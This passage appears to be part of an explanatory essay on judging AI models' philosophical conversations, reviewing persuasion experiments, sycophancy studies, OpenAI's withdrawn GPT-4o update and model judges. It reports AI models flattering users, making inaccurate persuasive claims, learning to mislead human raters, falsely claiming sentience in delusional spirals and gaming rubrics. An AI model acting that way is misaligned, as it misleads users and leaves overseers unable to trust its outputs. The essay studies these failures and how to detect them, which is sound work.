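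Landes and colleagues point out that being convinced by a model's reasons can help people grow morally and intellectually, while deferring to the model can prevent this. A belief-change experiment can begin to distinguish persuasion from deference by including a group that sees only the model's verdict. If that group's beliefs change as much as those of the group that sees the argument, the experiment gives no evidence that the argument persuaded anyone.

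### Philosophy classes and meat

A change in belief is easier to interpret if experts largely agree on which direction would be an improvement. Partly for this reason, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer chose to study meat-eating in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* Philosophers who write about factory-farmed meat mostly agree that it would be better for typical North Americans to eat less of it. They disagree mainly about whether avoiding it is morally required or just morally good.

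The experiment involved 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at a Californian university. About half read an article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, while the rest did the same with an article on giving to charity. Each group could also watch a related video. About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

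Students might say this just to please a teacher, so the researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of them. The share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change, because philosophy professors condemn meat-eating more often than other professors but report eating about as much meat.

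It is less clear what changed the students' minds. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who taught the meat classes were vegetarians. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence had the most effect and rational argument the least, while his co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger role.

The three philosophers tested some of these explanations in a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). This time 730 students read the article, only half saw a film with factory-farm footage, and the teaching assistants had a variety of diets. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between those who saw the film and those who didn't. Meat purchases fell again, possibly by more among those who saw the film.

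So the film wasn't needed to change students' opinions, but the change still doesn't show that they recognised a good argument. In both studies, every article about meat argued against eating it. If researchers gave some classes an equally polished article in favour of eating meat, and opinion moved just as far the other way, the original shift would look more like trust in whatever a philosophy course assigns.

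### Arguments for giving to charity

Researchers can also test whether an argument persuades people by measuring donations. In *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022), Schwitzgebel, McVey and May gave online participants a philosophical argument for donating, a true story about a child whom a charity had helped, both of these, or a control text such as a passage from a physics textbook. In one experiment, which Schwitzgebel describes in *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments* (2022), each participant had a 10% chance of winning $10 and decided in advance how much of it to give away. People who read the argument gave about $4 on average, the same as those who read about physics. People who read the story gave about $1 more, and adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference.

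Some other arguments did raise donations. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran a contest to find some, and received 90 entries. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports that, among 2,161 people, reading one of five promising entries rather than a control text raised donations by about $1. In a second experiment, 8,982 people each read one of the 90 entries. Arguments that mentioned children or the specific impact of a donation did better than others.

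Schwitzgebel's *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (2024) reports, in a preliminary analysis, an average donation of $3.76 for arguments that mentioned children and $3.26 for the rest. Arguments that answered specific objections averaged $3.29, compared with $3.45 for the rest. This second difference was barely statistically significant, and Schwitzgebel tested 20 features, so it may well be due to chance. Most philosophers would count answering objections as a virtue in an argument, but there is no sign that it increased donations.

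Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) found in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* that a philosophical argument raised donations, and that its effect did not differ significantly from that of an appeal built around a picture of a child in need. Philosophical arguments can therefore have practical effects, but donations are a poor way to grade them, since a picture can also raise donations without making an argument.

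### More persuasive and less accurate

Researchers can use factual claims to check whether persuasion and quality go together. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up a month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

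The researchers then used another model to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The most persuasive instruction was to focus on facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence instruction, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

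In another test, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a user's beliefs, then chose the reply predicted to be most persuasive from at least 12 at every turn. A developer that adopted belief change as a measure of quality would do something similar. For two open models, this method raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

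Models seem to persuade by making many claims, and to make more mistakes when they do so. In the most persuasive conditions, they made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of these (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, and 16% of these (about one) were inaccurate. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

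Philosophical conversations could have the same problem without anyone noticing. If seven of a model's 22 considerations about teletransportation relied on an equivocation, no fact-checker would catch them, and the measured change in users' beliefs might still look excellent.

### Arguing a randomly chosen side

An evaluator can test how much persuasion depends on the view itself by having the model defend it to some users and attack it to others, chosen at random. Suppose the view is that the traveller survives, and everyone starts near 50. Suppose also that users move 12 points towards the view when the model defends it and 11 points away when the model attacks it.

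We can treat each change as the sum of a common shift, *c*, which is the same in both groups, and a shift towards whichever side the model argues, *p*:

*c* + *p* = 12

*c* − *p* = −11

Adding the equations gives *c* = 0.5, and subtracting them gives *p* = 11.5, so nearly all the movement depends on the coin toss. An evaluator who had tested only the defence would have reported a gain of 12 points for survival, and might have called it progress if they already believed in survival. But the same model would have moved similar people almost as far in the other direction, and at most one of those changes can be towards the truth.

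Even ideal reasoners could show this pattern if there are strong arguments on both sides and they heard only one side, just as a juror who has heard only the prosecution should be more inclined to convict. So the pattern doesn't mean that the users were gullible or the arguments bad.

A lopsided result wouldn't show that the view is true, either. If the changes were +12 and −3, the common shift would be 4.5 points in favour of survival. But the model might be better at defending survival than attacking it, or the users might already have heard the objections. The scale can also distort the result, because users who start at 5 can't move down by 11.

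The best-known experiments of this kind are about conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's belief in them. That is encouraging because most conspiracy theories are false, but it doesn't show whether the model would have been less persuasive arguing for them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. The last two columns apply the equations above to the results.

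| Model | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | Shift towards assigned side | Common shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 12.9 | +0.8 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o told to use accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 7.8 | −3.2 |

The researchers checked the theories against online sources and classified 91% as false. But unless the model had instructions to be accurate, the average change in users' beliefs gave almost no indication of which side was right. There is little reason to trust belief change on philosophical questions like teletransportation if it can't distinguish true claims from false ones about chemtrails.

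The instruction to be accurate made a big difference, partly because the model then failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. But accurate statements could still mislead, because the model could select suggestive facts and leave out the context. Among ordinary GPT-4o's pro-conspiracy conversations, belief still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter with the most accurate claims. So checking every sentence of a philosophical conversation for accuracy wouldn't be enough.

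The averages also don't show that one side produced more large changes. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole distribution of changes. Costello and colleagues left out a control group because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who discussed an unrelated topic. Studies of philosophical questions should include a control group, because many people will never have thought about the question before.

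In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned as a utilitarian, and the other as a deontologist, from moral rules. They randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots and then judge whether the harmful act in each dilemma was appropriate. The two theories conflict in ten of the dilemmas. In the other ten, the harmful act does so little good that both theories reject it.

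This mixture makes it possible to score the two inclinations separately. The standard formulas are

*U* = share of harms rejected where the theories agree − share rejected where they conflict

*D* = share rejected where they conflict / (1 − *U*)

where *U* is the utilitarian score and *D* the deontological one. Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms where the theories agree and six of the ten where they conflict has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86.

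Each chatbot moved people towards its own theory. After the conversations, the deontological group's average *D* was 0.90 standard deviations above the utilitarian group's, and the utilitarian group's average *U* was 0.98 standard deviations above the deontological group's. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments instead of going along with them superficially. They think two weeks is long enough to limit the role of memory, but everyone judged the same 20 dilemmas again, so some people may have repeated answers they remembered. New dilemmas would better test whether people had adopted a principle.

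It is important to decide by coin toss which way the chatbot argues, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, whether or not anyone has tried to persuade them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Among people who received both kinds of persuasion, the average low rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and the average high rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and the changes were still there two weeks later. Drift would also move ratings in these directions. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out as the explanation, but they could have ruled it out by design if they had chosen the directions at random.

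Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on free will or machine consciousness. An experiment on machine consciousness would need an extra precaution, because users may treat a chatbot's claims about its own experience as testimony. Researchers could have the chatbot argue about a different AI system instead.

### Testing what users can do

Two models could both move users' beliefs 11 points away from survival, one by explaining the problem of the two copies and the other by ridiculing belief in survival. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to test what users can do after the conversation.

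One test is to have users state the view they have just heard attacked. In what the economist Bryan Caplan calls an ideological Turing test, people write as if they held an opposing view, and judges who do hold it try to tell their statements from genuine ones. Suppose the judges accept 80% of the statements by real believers in survival, 30% of those by users who haven't yet talked to the model, and 55% of those by users who have. The conversation has then closed half the gap between users and believers. Users who heard only ridicule would probably do no better than before, and might do worse.

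Users could pass by copying the model's phrases, so the evaluator should close the conversation before they write and let a judge ask a follow-up question. For example, a judge who believes in survival might ask what the view implies if the scanner fails to destroy the original body. A control group could spend the same time reading a good encyclopaedia article, since a model that teaches people less than the article has not contributed much.

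Another test is to give users new arguments and ask whether each has a flaw. Some of the arguments must be sound, or users could do well just by becoming more suspicious. Suppose that before the conversation users object to 50% of the flawed arguments and 20% of the sound ones, and that afterwards they object to 70% and 40%. They catch more flaws, but the difference between the two rates is still 30 points, so they haven't become better at telling good arguments from bad ones. They would have improved if they objected to 70% of the flawed arguments and still only 20% of the sound ones.

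An evaluator can also ask whether users' reasons fit their credences. Suppose a user raises her credence that the traveller survives from 50 to 75, and explains that the copy would remember stepping into the booth. People who think the traveller dies accept this too, so it can't explain her change of mind without a further premise about why memory matters. The evaluator can point this out and ask for her credence again. If she agrees that the reason doesn't favour survival but stays at 75, something else was supporting her belief, possibly the model's confident tone.

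This follow-up question is necessary because people readily invent reasons for judgments they have already made. Krügel and colleagues think this may have happened in their experiments. Participants who followed the advice rated it more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT than when they thought it came from a moral advisor, although the text was identical.

Written work can record people's reasons before and after they use a model. In the small essay study in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, the researchers asked each student for an initial position and reasons before the student used any AI. Graders who didn't know which draft was which could compare the reasons in the essay written after using ChatGPT with those in the version revised after exploring the map. But every student used ChatGPT first, so a better second draft might only reflect the extra time. A larger study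 could reverse the order for half of the students.

### When beliefs don't move

Many philosophers would object to using belief change as a measure at all, because good philosophy often leaves people with the same opinion or makes them less sure of it. A student can spend a term on free will, learn a great deal and still hold the view she started with. If evaluators rewarded changes of opinion, they would prefer a model that changed her mind in ten minutes to one that taught her just as much as that term but left her view unchanged.

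The average change in users' beliefs is a poor score, partly because an average of zero can hide large changes. For example, half the users may have gone up by 20 points and the other half down by 20. Evaluators can detect this by measuring the size of each person's change, regardless of direction, and comparing the results with those from a control group.

A loss of confidence can also look like evidence against a view. Suppose people's confidence that the traveller survives starts at 90, then falls to 65 when the model attacks that view and to 85 when the model defends it. The average fall is 15 points. But people who start equally confident that the traveller dies might lose just as much confidence, because serious discussion of the question reveals difficulties they hadn't considered. An evaluator should check both groups before concluding that the arguments favour one side.

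A credence that doesn't change is harder to interpret. Two users can both have 50% credence in survival, one because she has never thought about it and the other because she knows the main arguments and finds them evenly balanced. They will probably respond differently to new arguments. Suppose both read the argument that the copy must be the traveller because it remembers stepping into the booth. The newcomer might go up to 65%, while the better-informed user might notice the two senses of "remember" and stay at 50%.

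A user who isn't moved by a broken argument may just be stubborn, so the evaluator also needs to show both users a sound argument they haven't seen, such as a proof that two claims they both accept are inconsistent with a third. A good measure of judgment is how far sound arguments move someone minus how far broken ones do. Someone who ignores every argument scores zero, as does someone who is moved equally by all of them. A conversation that raises this score has improved the user's judgment, even if her credence in survival is 50 both before and after.

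## When do scores reward engagement instead of rigour?

Users can show that they liked a conversation with one click, but finding out whether it improved their judgement takes several tests and a control group. Companies that run chatbots therefore know much more about engagement (how much users like, continue or return to conversations) than about whether anyone understood an argument better.

Suppose a user argues that the traveller must survive teletransportation because the copy remembers stepping into the booth. A chatbot could call this a profound insight and develop it for three paragraphs, or it could point out that the argument uses "remember" in two senses. Users may give the first kind of reply more thumbs-up clicks, and a developer can train a reward model to predict those clicks. The reward model then scores the chatbot's replies, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more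 likely. The data doesn't record why users clicked. If praise and confident elaboration predicted a thumbs-up, the chatbot will produce more of both, whether or not its arguments improve. The developer can then repeat the process with clicks on the new replies.

This process is likely to produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering its user ahead of accuracy or good argument.

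### Picking the best of 16 replies

A small calculation shows when a preference for pleasing replies damages the arguments in them. Suppose a chatbot writes 16 replies to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, where

score = 0.3 × rigour + 0.7 × appeal

Rigour and appeal each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 draws from such a curve is 1.77 on average. If ρ is the correlation between rigour and appeal, the winning reply's expected rigour is

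1.77 × (0.3 + 0.7ρ) / √(0.58 + 0.42ρ)

where the part after 1.77 is the correlation between rigour and the score.

| Correlation between rigour and appeal | Change in rigour | Change in appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1.07 | +1.66 |
| 0 | +0.70 | +1.62 |
| −0.5 | −0.15 | +1.60 |

When rigour and appeal are uncorrelated, rigour rises by 0.70 standard deviations, because the reward model gives a higher score to the more rigorous of two equally appealing replies. Selecting for rigour alone would have raised it by 1.77. Rigour starts to fall once the correlation drops below −3/7, or about −0.43. Appeal rises by nearly the same amount in every row, so a developer who looked only at users' ratings couldn't tell whether the arguments were getting better or worse.

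The relevant correlation between rigour and appeal is the one among a single model's replies to one user. Across all writing, the correlation is probably positive, since muddled texts are unpleasant to read. But one model's replies are all fluent, and a reply that spends a paragraph on an objection has less room for reassurance. Among these replies, the more rigorous ones could well appeal more to the user when the user is right and less when the user is wrong.

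So a score that mostly rewards appeal can improve arguments or damage them. The calculation doesn't show which happens in real systems, because nobody has measured these weights or correlations for philosophical answers. It also treats the 16 replies as fixed, whereas training changes what the model writes and can make replies far more appealing than any in the original batch.

### What raters prefer

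Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots. In one experiment they asked for feedback on arguments and added a sentence such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The chatbots gave the same argument more positive feedback when the user said they liked it and more negative feedback when the user said they disliked it.

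"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether raters encourage models to agree with users, using 15,000 pairs of responses from which crowdworkers had picked the better one. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response won, though the effect was modest. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also helped a response win.

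"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also reports a real experiment like the best-of-16 calculation, in which the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 picked the best of up to 32 replies. This made replies less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes, so appeal and accuracy were not in strong conflict on those tasks. But the same reward model did better still when its prompt included a request for truthful answers, and some forms of sycophancy, including biased feedback, increased during Claude 2's training.

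Agreeing with a user is often correct, which is a problem for much of this research. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. For three sets of human preferences, it reports how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. It also gives figures for contested claims, on which there is serious evidence or expert disagreement on both sides, as there is for many philosophical claims.

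| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users comparing models | +8.6 | +19.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +3.3 |

The preference for agreement was weak overall but stronger on contested moral claims in all three datasets. It was much weaker in Community Alignment than in the other two, which suggests developers can reduce the problem by changing whom they ask and how.

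Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. In one test, a user describes their beliefs and then asks the model to choose between two answers to a question about politics, language research or philosophy. The philosophy questions were based on the PhilPapers survey. A model that ignored the user would match their opinion about half the time. The finished models matched it 92% to 94% of the time, so a user who believes in free will could easily mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation.

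Models picked up most of this tendency before preference training, while learning to predict text and then to imitate example answers. Philosophy was a partial exception. In the model Tülu 3, preference training raised agreement by 7.2 points, mainly on philosophical questions, where agreement had barely changed in the previous stage. In OLMo 3, the largest rise (11.7 points) came in a final stage that rewarded answers a program could verify and used no human preferences.

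Yang and colleagues point out that other models that had already had preference training wrote many of the example answers, so human preferences may already have influenced the chatbot through those answers. Either way, a developer who repairs the reward model can't assume that this also fixes the finished chatbot.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

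OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the best-of-16 calculation, this corresponds to shifting weight from rigour to appeal. If the correlation between the two is −0.5, rigour rises by 0.88 with equal weights but falls by 0.15 when rigour is weighted 0.3 and appeal 0.7.

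OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also used users' approval to help train the model, so the user trial was poorly suited to detecting whether the model had learned to win approval.

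OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks. The company has since committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users' ratings look good.

Approval can also rise because people miss mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether models' answers to difficult questions and programming problems were correct. Preference training didn't make the models better at these tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. The researchers detected this by checking people's judgements against an answer key. Without one, as in philosophy, they would have seen only higher ratings.

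### How much flattery do users want?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. After eight rounds, people whose chatbot treated their behaviour as justified rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

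In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the people in the first group also rated the responses 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. They called the flattering chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as the others used those words for the critical one, so a user's report that an answer was unbiased is poor evidence that it was. But the experiment compared a chatbot that always took the user's side with one that condemned the user, so the higher ratings could reflect dislike of being blamed as much as enjoyment of flattery.

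In a follow-up that added a neutral chatbot, 500 people talked briefly to sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, then chose one to continue with (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. In another experiment from the paper, with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot made people feel more cared for and valued than the neutral one did, but was not detectably better at providing practical advice and new perspectives. Users can apparently distinguish feeling cared for from getting advice or new perspectives when asked about each separately.

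The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Each person said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for the person's side than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up closer together than those who didn't, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected chatbot users to end up further apart.

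Users seem to have learned something from the chatbot despite its bias. When Conlon and Schwardmann made it more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. This suggests that flattery increases a chatbot's appeal only up to a point, so market pressure may not make chatbots ever more sycophantic. But the most popular level of flattery could still be too high for good philosophy. A user who hears 63% more arguments for her own view of personal identity gets a poor summary of the debate, even if she also learns an objection she hadn't known.

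### Giving in, or changing one's mind?

Users can also press a chatbot with philosophical arguments. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) assembled 90 questions, 40 of which they wrote, to test whether models abandon reasonable positions under such pressure. In one, the user says that a commitment to avoiding harm is a stable value and asks whether the model agrees. In a second version, the user cites Dennett's theory of consciousness to argue that such a "value" is only a story constructed afterwards about competing processes, and asks whether this changes the model's position. In a longer version, the user adds Parfit's view that psychological continuity comes in degrees and asks whether the model should revise its position entirely. Other questions use ancient scepticism, the denial of moral facts, or attacks on the authority of the model's reasoning.

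GPT-4o judged whether each model had kept its position, partly given it up or fully given it up. Nemotron 3 Super, a large Nvidia model, at least partly gave up its position on 23.3% of questions, the lowest share of any model. Ministral 8B, a small Mistral model, had the highest, at 86.7%. Full reversals were much rarer, and Ministral also had the most of these, at 12.2%.

A model with a low score on the first challenge wasn't necessarily stable. When Au and Noronha gave four of the models a second challenge from another philosopher, Nemotron's answers got worse in 31.6% of cases. Mistral Small had given way more often on the first challenge but recovered in 50.9% of cases.

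These figures are hard to interpret because the scoring doesn't distinguish hedging from changing position. A model that still endorsed avoiding harm, but had become less sure that its values were stable, could count as having partly given in, even though this might be the best answer available after reading Dennett. When two people labelled the same 30 cases, their agreement on whether the model had given in at all was low (kappa = 0.395).

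The test also counts every concession as a failure, so a model that never conceded anything would get a perfect score. In the most effective single prompt they tried, Au and Noronha told the model that philosophical claims about truth, harm or the self don't by themselves justify revising factual or safety-critical claims. This instruction is sensible when someone cites the sceptic Pyrrho to get a dangerous answer about drug doses, but it could stop the model from learning anything in a seminar on the self. Au and Noronha warn that stronger interventions, which change how the model computes its answers, might also block legitimate changes of mind, and their experiments were too small to rule this out.

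An evaluator can tell a justified change of mind from capitulation by varying what the user wants while keeping the argument the same. Suppose a model has endorsed the simple rule that anyone with an exact copy of the traveller's mind is the traveller. The user presents the two-copies argument in every conversation, but in one set says that it is decisive, and in the other says that they accept the rule and hope it holds up. The argument refutes the rule either way. If the model abandons the rule in 90% of the first set and 40% of the second, more than half of its apparent changes of mind in the first set were deference.

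The evaluator can also apply pressure without an argument, by having the user say only that they have studied the question for twenty years and the model is wrong. An expert's opinion is some evidence, so a slight loss of confidence would be reasonable, but a complete reversal wouldn't. After a model has changed its answer, the user can say that they preferred the first one. If the model changes back without being given a new reason, it is following the user's preference.

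How much the model concedes also matters. The two-copies argument gives it no reason to abandon the amended rule, which requires a single copy. If the model concluded that nobody ever survives anything, it would concede far too much. In a good reply, the model identifies which claim it must give up and which nearby claims it can keep.

### Discoveries and awakenings

In a long conversation, small concessions can add up. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who, according to them or their families, had suffered psychological harm. A model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

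One of these users discussed supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. Another repeatedly pasted a message meant to preserve a chatbot's personality. The chatbot claimed the message had caused "emergent behavior" and told the user, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". A third, who was in love with the AI and believed it was sentient, died by suicide while messaging it.

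Philosophical topics are especially risky in conversations like these. A user who thinks they have proved a theorem can ask a mathematician or use a proof checker, but someone who thinks they have built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding" has no such test, and it isn't clear what would be different if they had failed. Without a test, the chatbot never has to retract a claim as false, and the user can take each new elaboration as further confirmation.

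Scores based on engagement would make these conversations look successful. Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship, and claims of sentience often appeared near those messages. The messages may not have caused the longer conversations, since someone who is already absorbed may both express affection and stay longer. The 19 people were also chosen because they were harmed, so their conversations can't show how common such cases are, or how often chatbots flatter users in ordinary conversations.

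Even people who assess such conversations for research can react to the style first. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, the "fancy language" of one version of ChatGPT at first led a rater to think it was reinforcing a user's delusion. On rereading, the rater found the same content "over and over again". Another rater described a GPT-4o conversation in which the chatbot claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me".

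Someone who has developed a theory with a chatbot can check it by starting again without the history, which removes one source of bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a description of the user directly before a question raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The user could also present the theory once as their own and once as the work of a rival they dislike. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that the feedback will be too kind in the first case and too harsh in the second. Objections that appear in both deserve an answer.

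### Why appeal still matters

Engagement still matters in philosophy, because readers have to pay attention to an argument before they can understand it. Suppose 20% of users finish a dry explanation of the two-copies problem, and 90% of those can then explain it to someone else. A livelier version is less thorough, so only 60% of those who finish can explain the problem, but 70% of users finish. Of all the users who start, 18% can explain the problem after the dry version and 42% after the lively one. An evaluator who tested only the people who finished would wrongly pick the dry version.

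Parfit's story of the teletransportation booth is a good example of appeal helping rigour. It raises nearly the same question as asking directly whether psychological continuity is sufficient for personal identity without physical continuity, and it makes readers notice that they have an opinion.

Sharma and colleagues found something similar in a different experiment, which used 266 common misconceptions to compare replies that convincingly defended the misconception with replies that corrected it. When the correction came without an explanation, Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, though the sycophantic reply still did better 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. A bare correction is accurate but doesn't help the user much, so some of the apparent preference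 for flattery may be a preference for explanations.

### Rigour can be faked too

Replacing user ratings with a model judge that follows a rubric may not avoid the problem, because rubrics can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that they had selected as likely to encourage sycophancy. The prompt didn't mention agreement, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on each rubric and, for comparison, on an opposite rubric. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposites. The difference is small, and rubrics for randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, but the experiment shows how a criterion that sounds reasonable can reward leaving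 a user's errors uncorrected.

A model could also game a rubric for rigour. It could score well for explicit premises by numbering its assertions, and for answering objections by choosing ones that nobody holds. Either tactic would make a reply look more like analytic philosophy without improving its argument.

Rewarding disagreement can also produce misleading scores. If every user in a sycophancy test is mistaken, a model that contradicts everyone would do very well. The test also needs users who are right, and a penalty for challenging them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader has a separate label for such challenges, "inappropriate pushback".

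### Keeping the two scores apart

One remedy is to score rigour and appeal separately and select on rigour first. A developer could keep the four most rigorous of the 16 replies and then choose the most appealing of those. If rigour and appeal are independent, the chosen reply is, on average, 1.20 standard deviations above the mean in rigour and 1.03 in appeal. If their correlation is −0.5, rigour still rises by about 1.1 and appeal by about 0.3, whereas selecting on the combined score lowered rigour. These gains assume that rigour is measured accurately. If the measure has a correlation of only 0.5 with real rigour, and appeal is unrelated to both, the gain in rigour halves to 0.60.

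Different people should score engagement and rigour. If one grader scores both, a general impression may affect each score, as seems to happen when referees rate originality and significance. Users can best judge whether they could follow a reply and wanted to continue, while philosophers who haven't seen the users' ratings can judge the argument.

Delaying ratings might help, but may not be enough by itself. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study of 1,364 people, those with a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. Changing the question may work better. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), users preferred a chatbot's original responses to those of a retrained version when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version's responses more often, although not significantly more than half the time. The study used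 personal questions, where self-discovery is an obvious aim. For a philosophical conversation, an evaluator could show users the best objection to what the chatbot told them before asking how good the chatbot's argument was.

Evaluators can also hide the user's opinion from graders and delete phrases such as "you're right" from the reply. Graders then can't reward agreement with the user, because they don't know what the user thinks, but a bad argument can still persuade them. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers compared replies to misconceptions they didn't hold themselves, and still sometimes preferred the reply that defended the misconception, especially on harder topics. Hiding the user's message also makes it difficult to judge whether the reply addressed that user's confusion, so a second grader should see the whole conversation.

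In a stronger test, two users ask the same model whether the copy's memories show that the traveller survives. One user says they believe in survival, and the other says they reject it. Graders see the replies but not the users' opinions, and record each reply's assessment of the argument's strength. If the model calls the argument compelling in one reply and an equivocation in the other, at least one assessment is wrong, and the evaluator can mark the model down without knowing whether the traveller survives.

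## Can models do the grading?

No panel of philosophers could keep up with the two billion tokens that Pensatura processes each day, or compare 16 drafts of every reply a chatbot sends. Developers therefore use model judges, language models that grade or rank texts. If a developer trains other models on the judge's scores, those models will learn to produce texts that the judge scores highly, including texts that it scores too highly by mistake.

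There are two common ways to get a grade from a model. For a direct score, the evaluator gives the model a text and a rubric and asks for a number. For a pairwise comparison, the evaluator gives it two texts and asks which is better. Direct scores can show that a whole batch of essays is poor, but the model may give nearly every essay 7 out of 10. Comparisons force the model to choose, but the winner may only be the better of two bad essays, and comparing every pair in a set of 100 essays takes 4,950 comparisons.

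### From comparisons to a ranking

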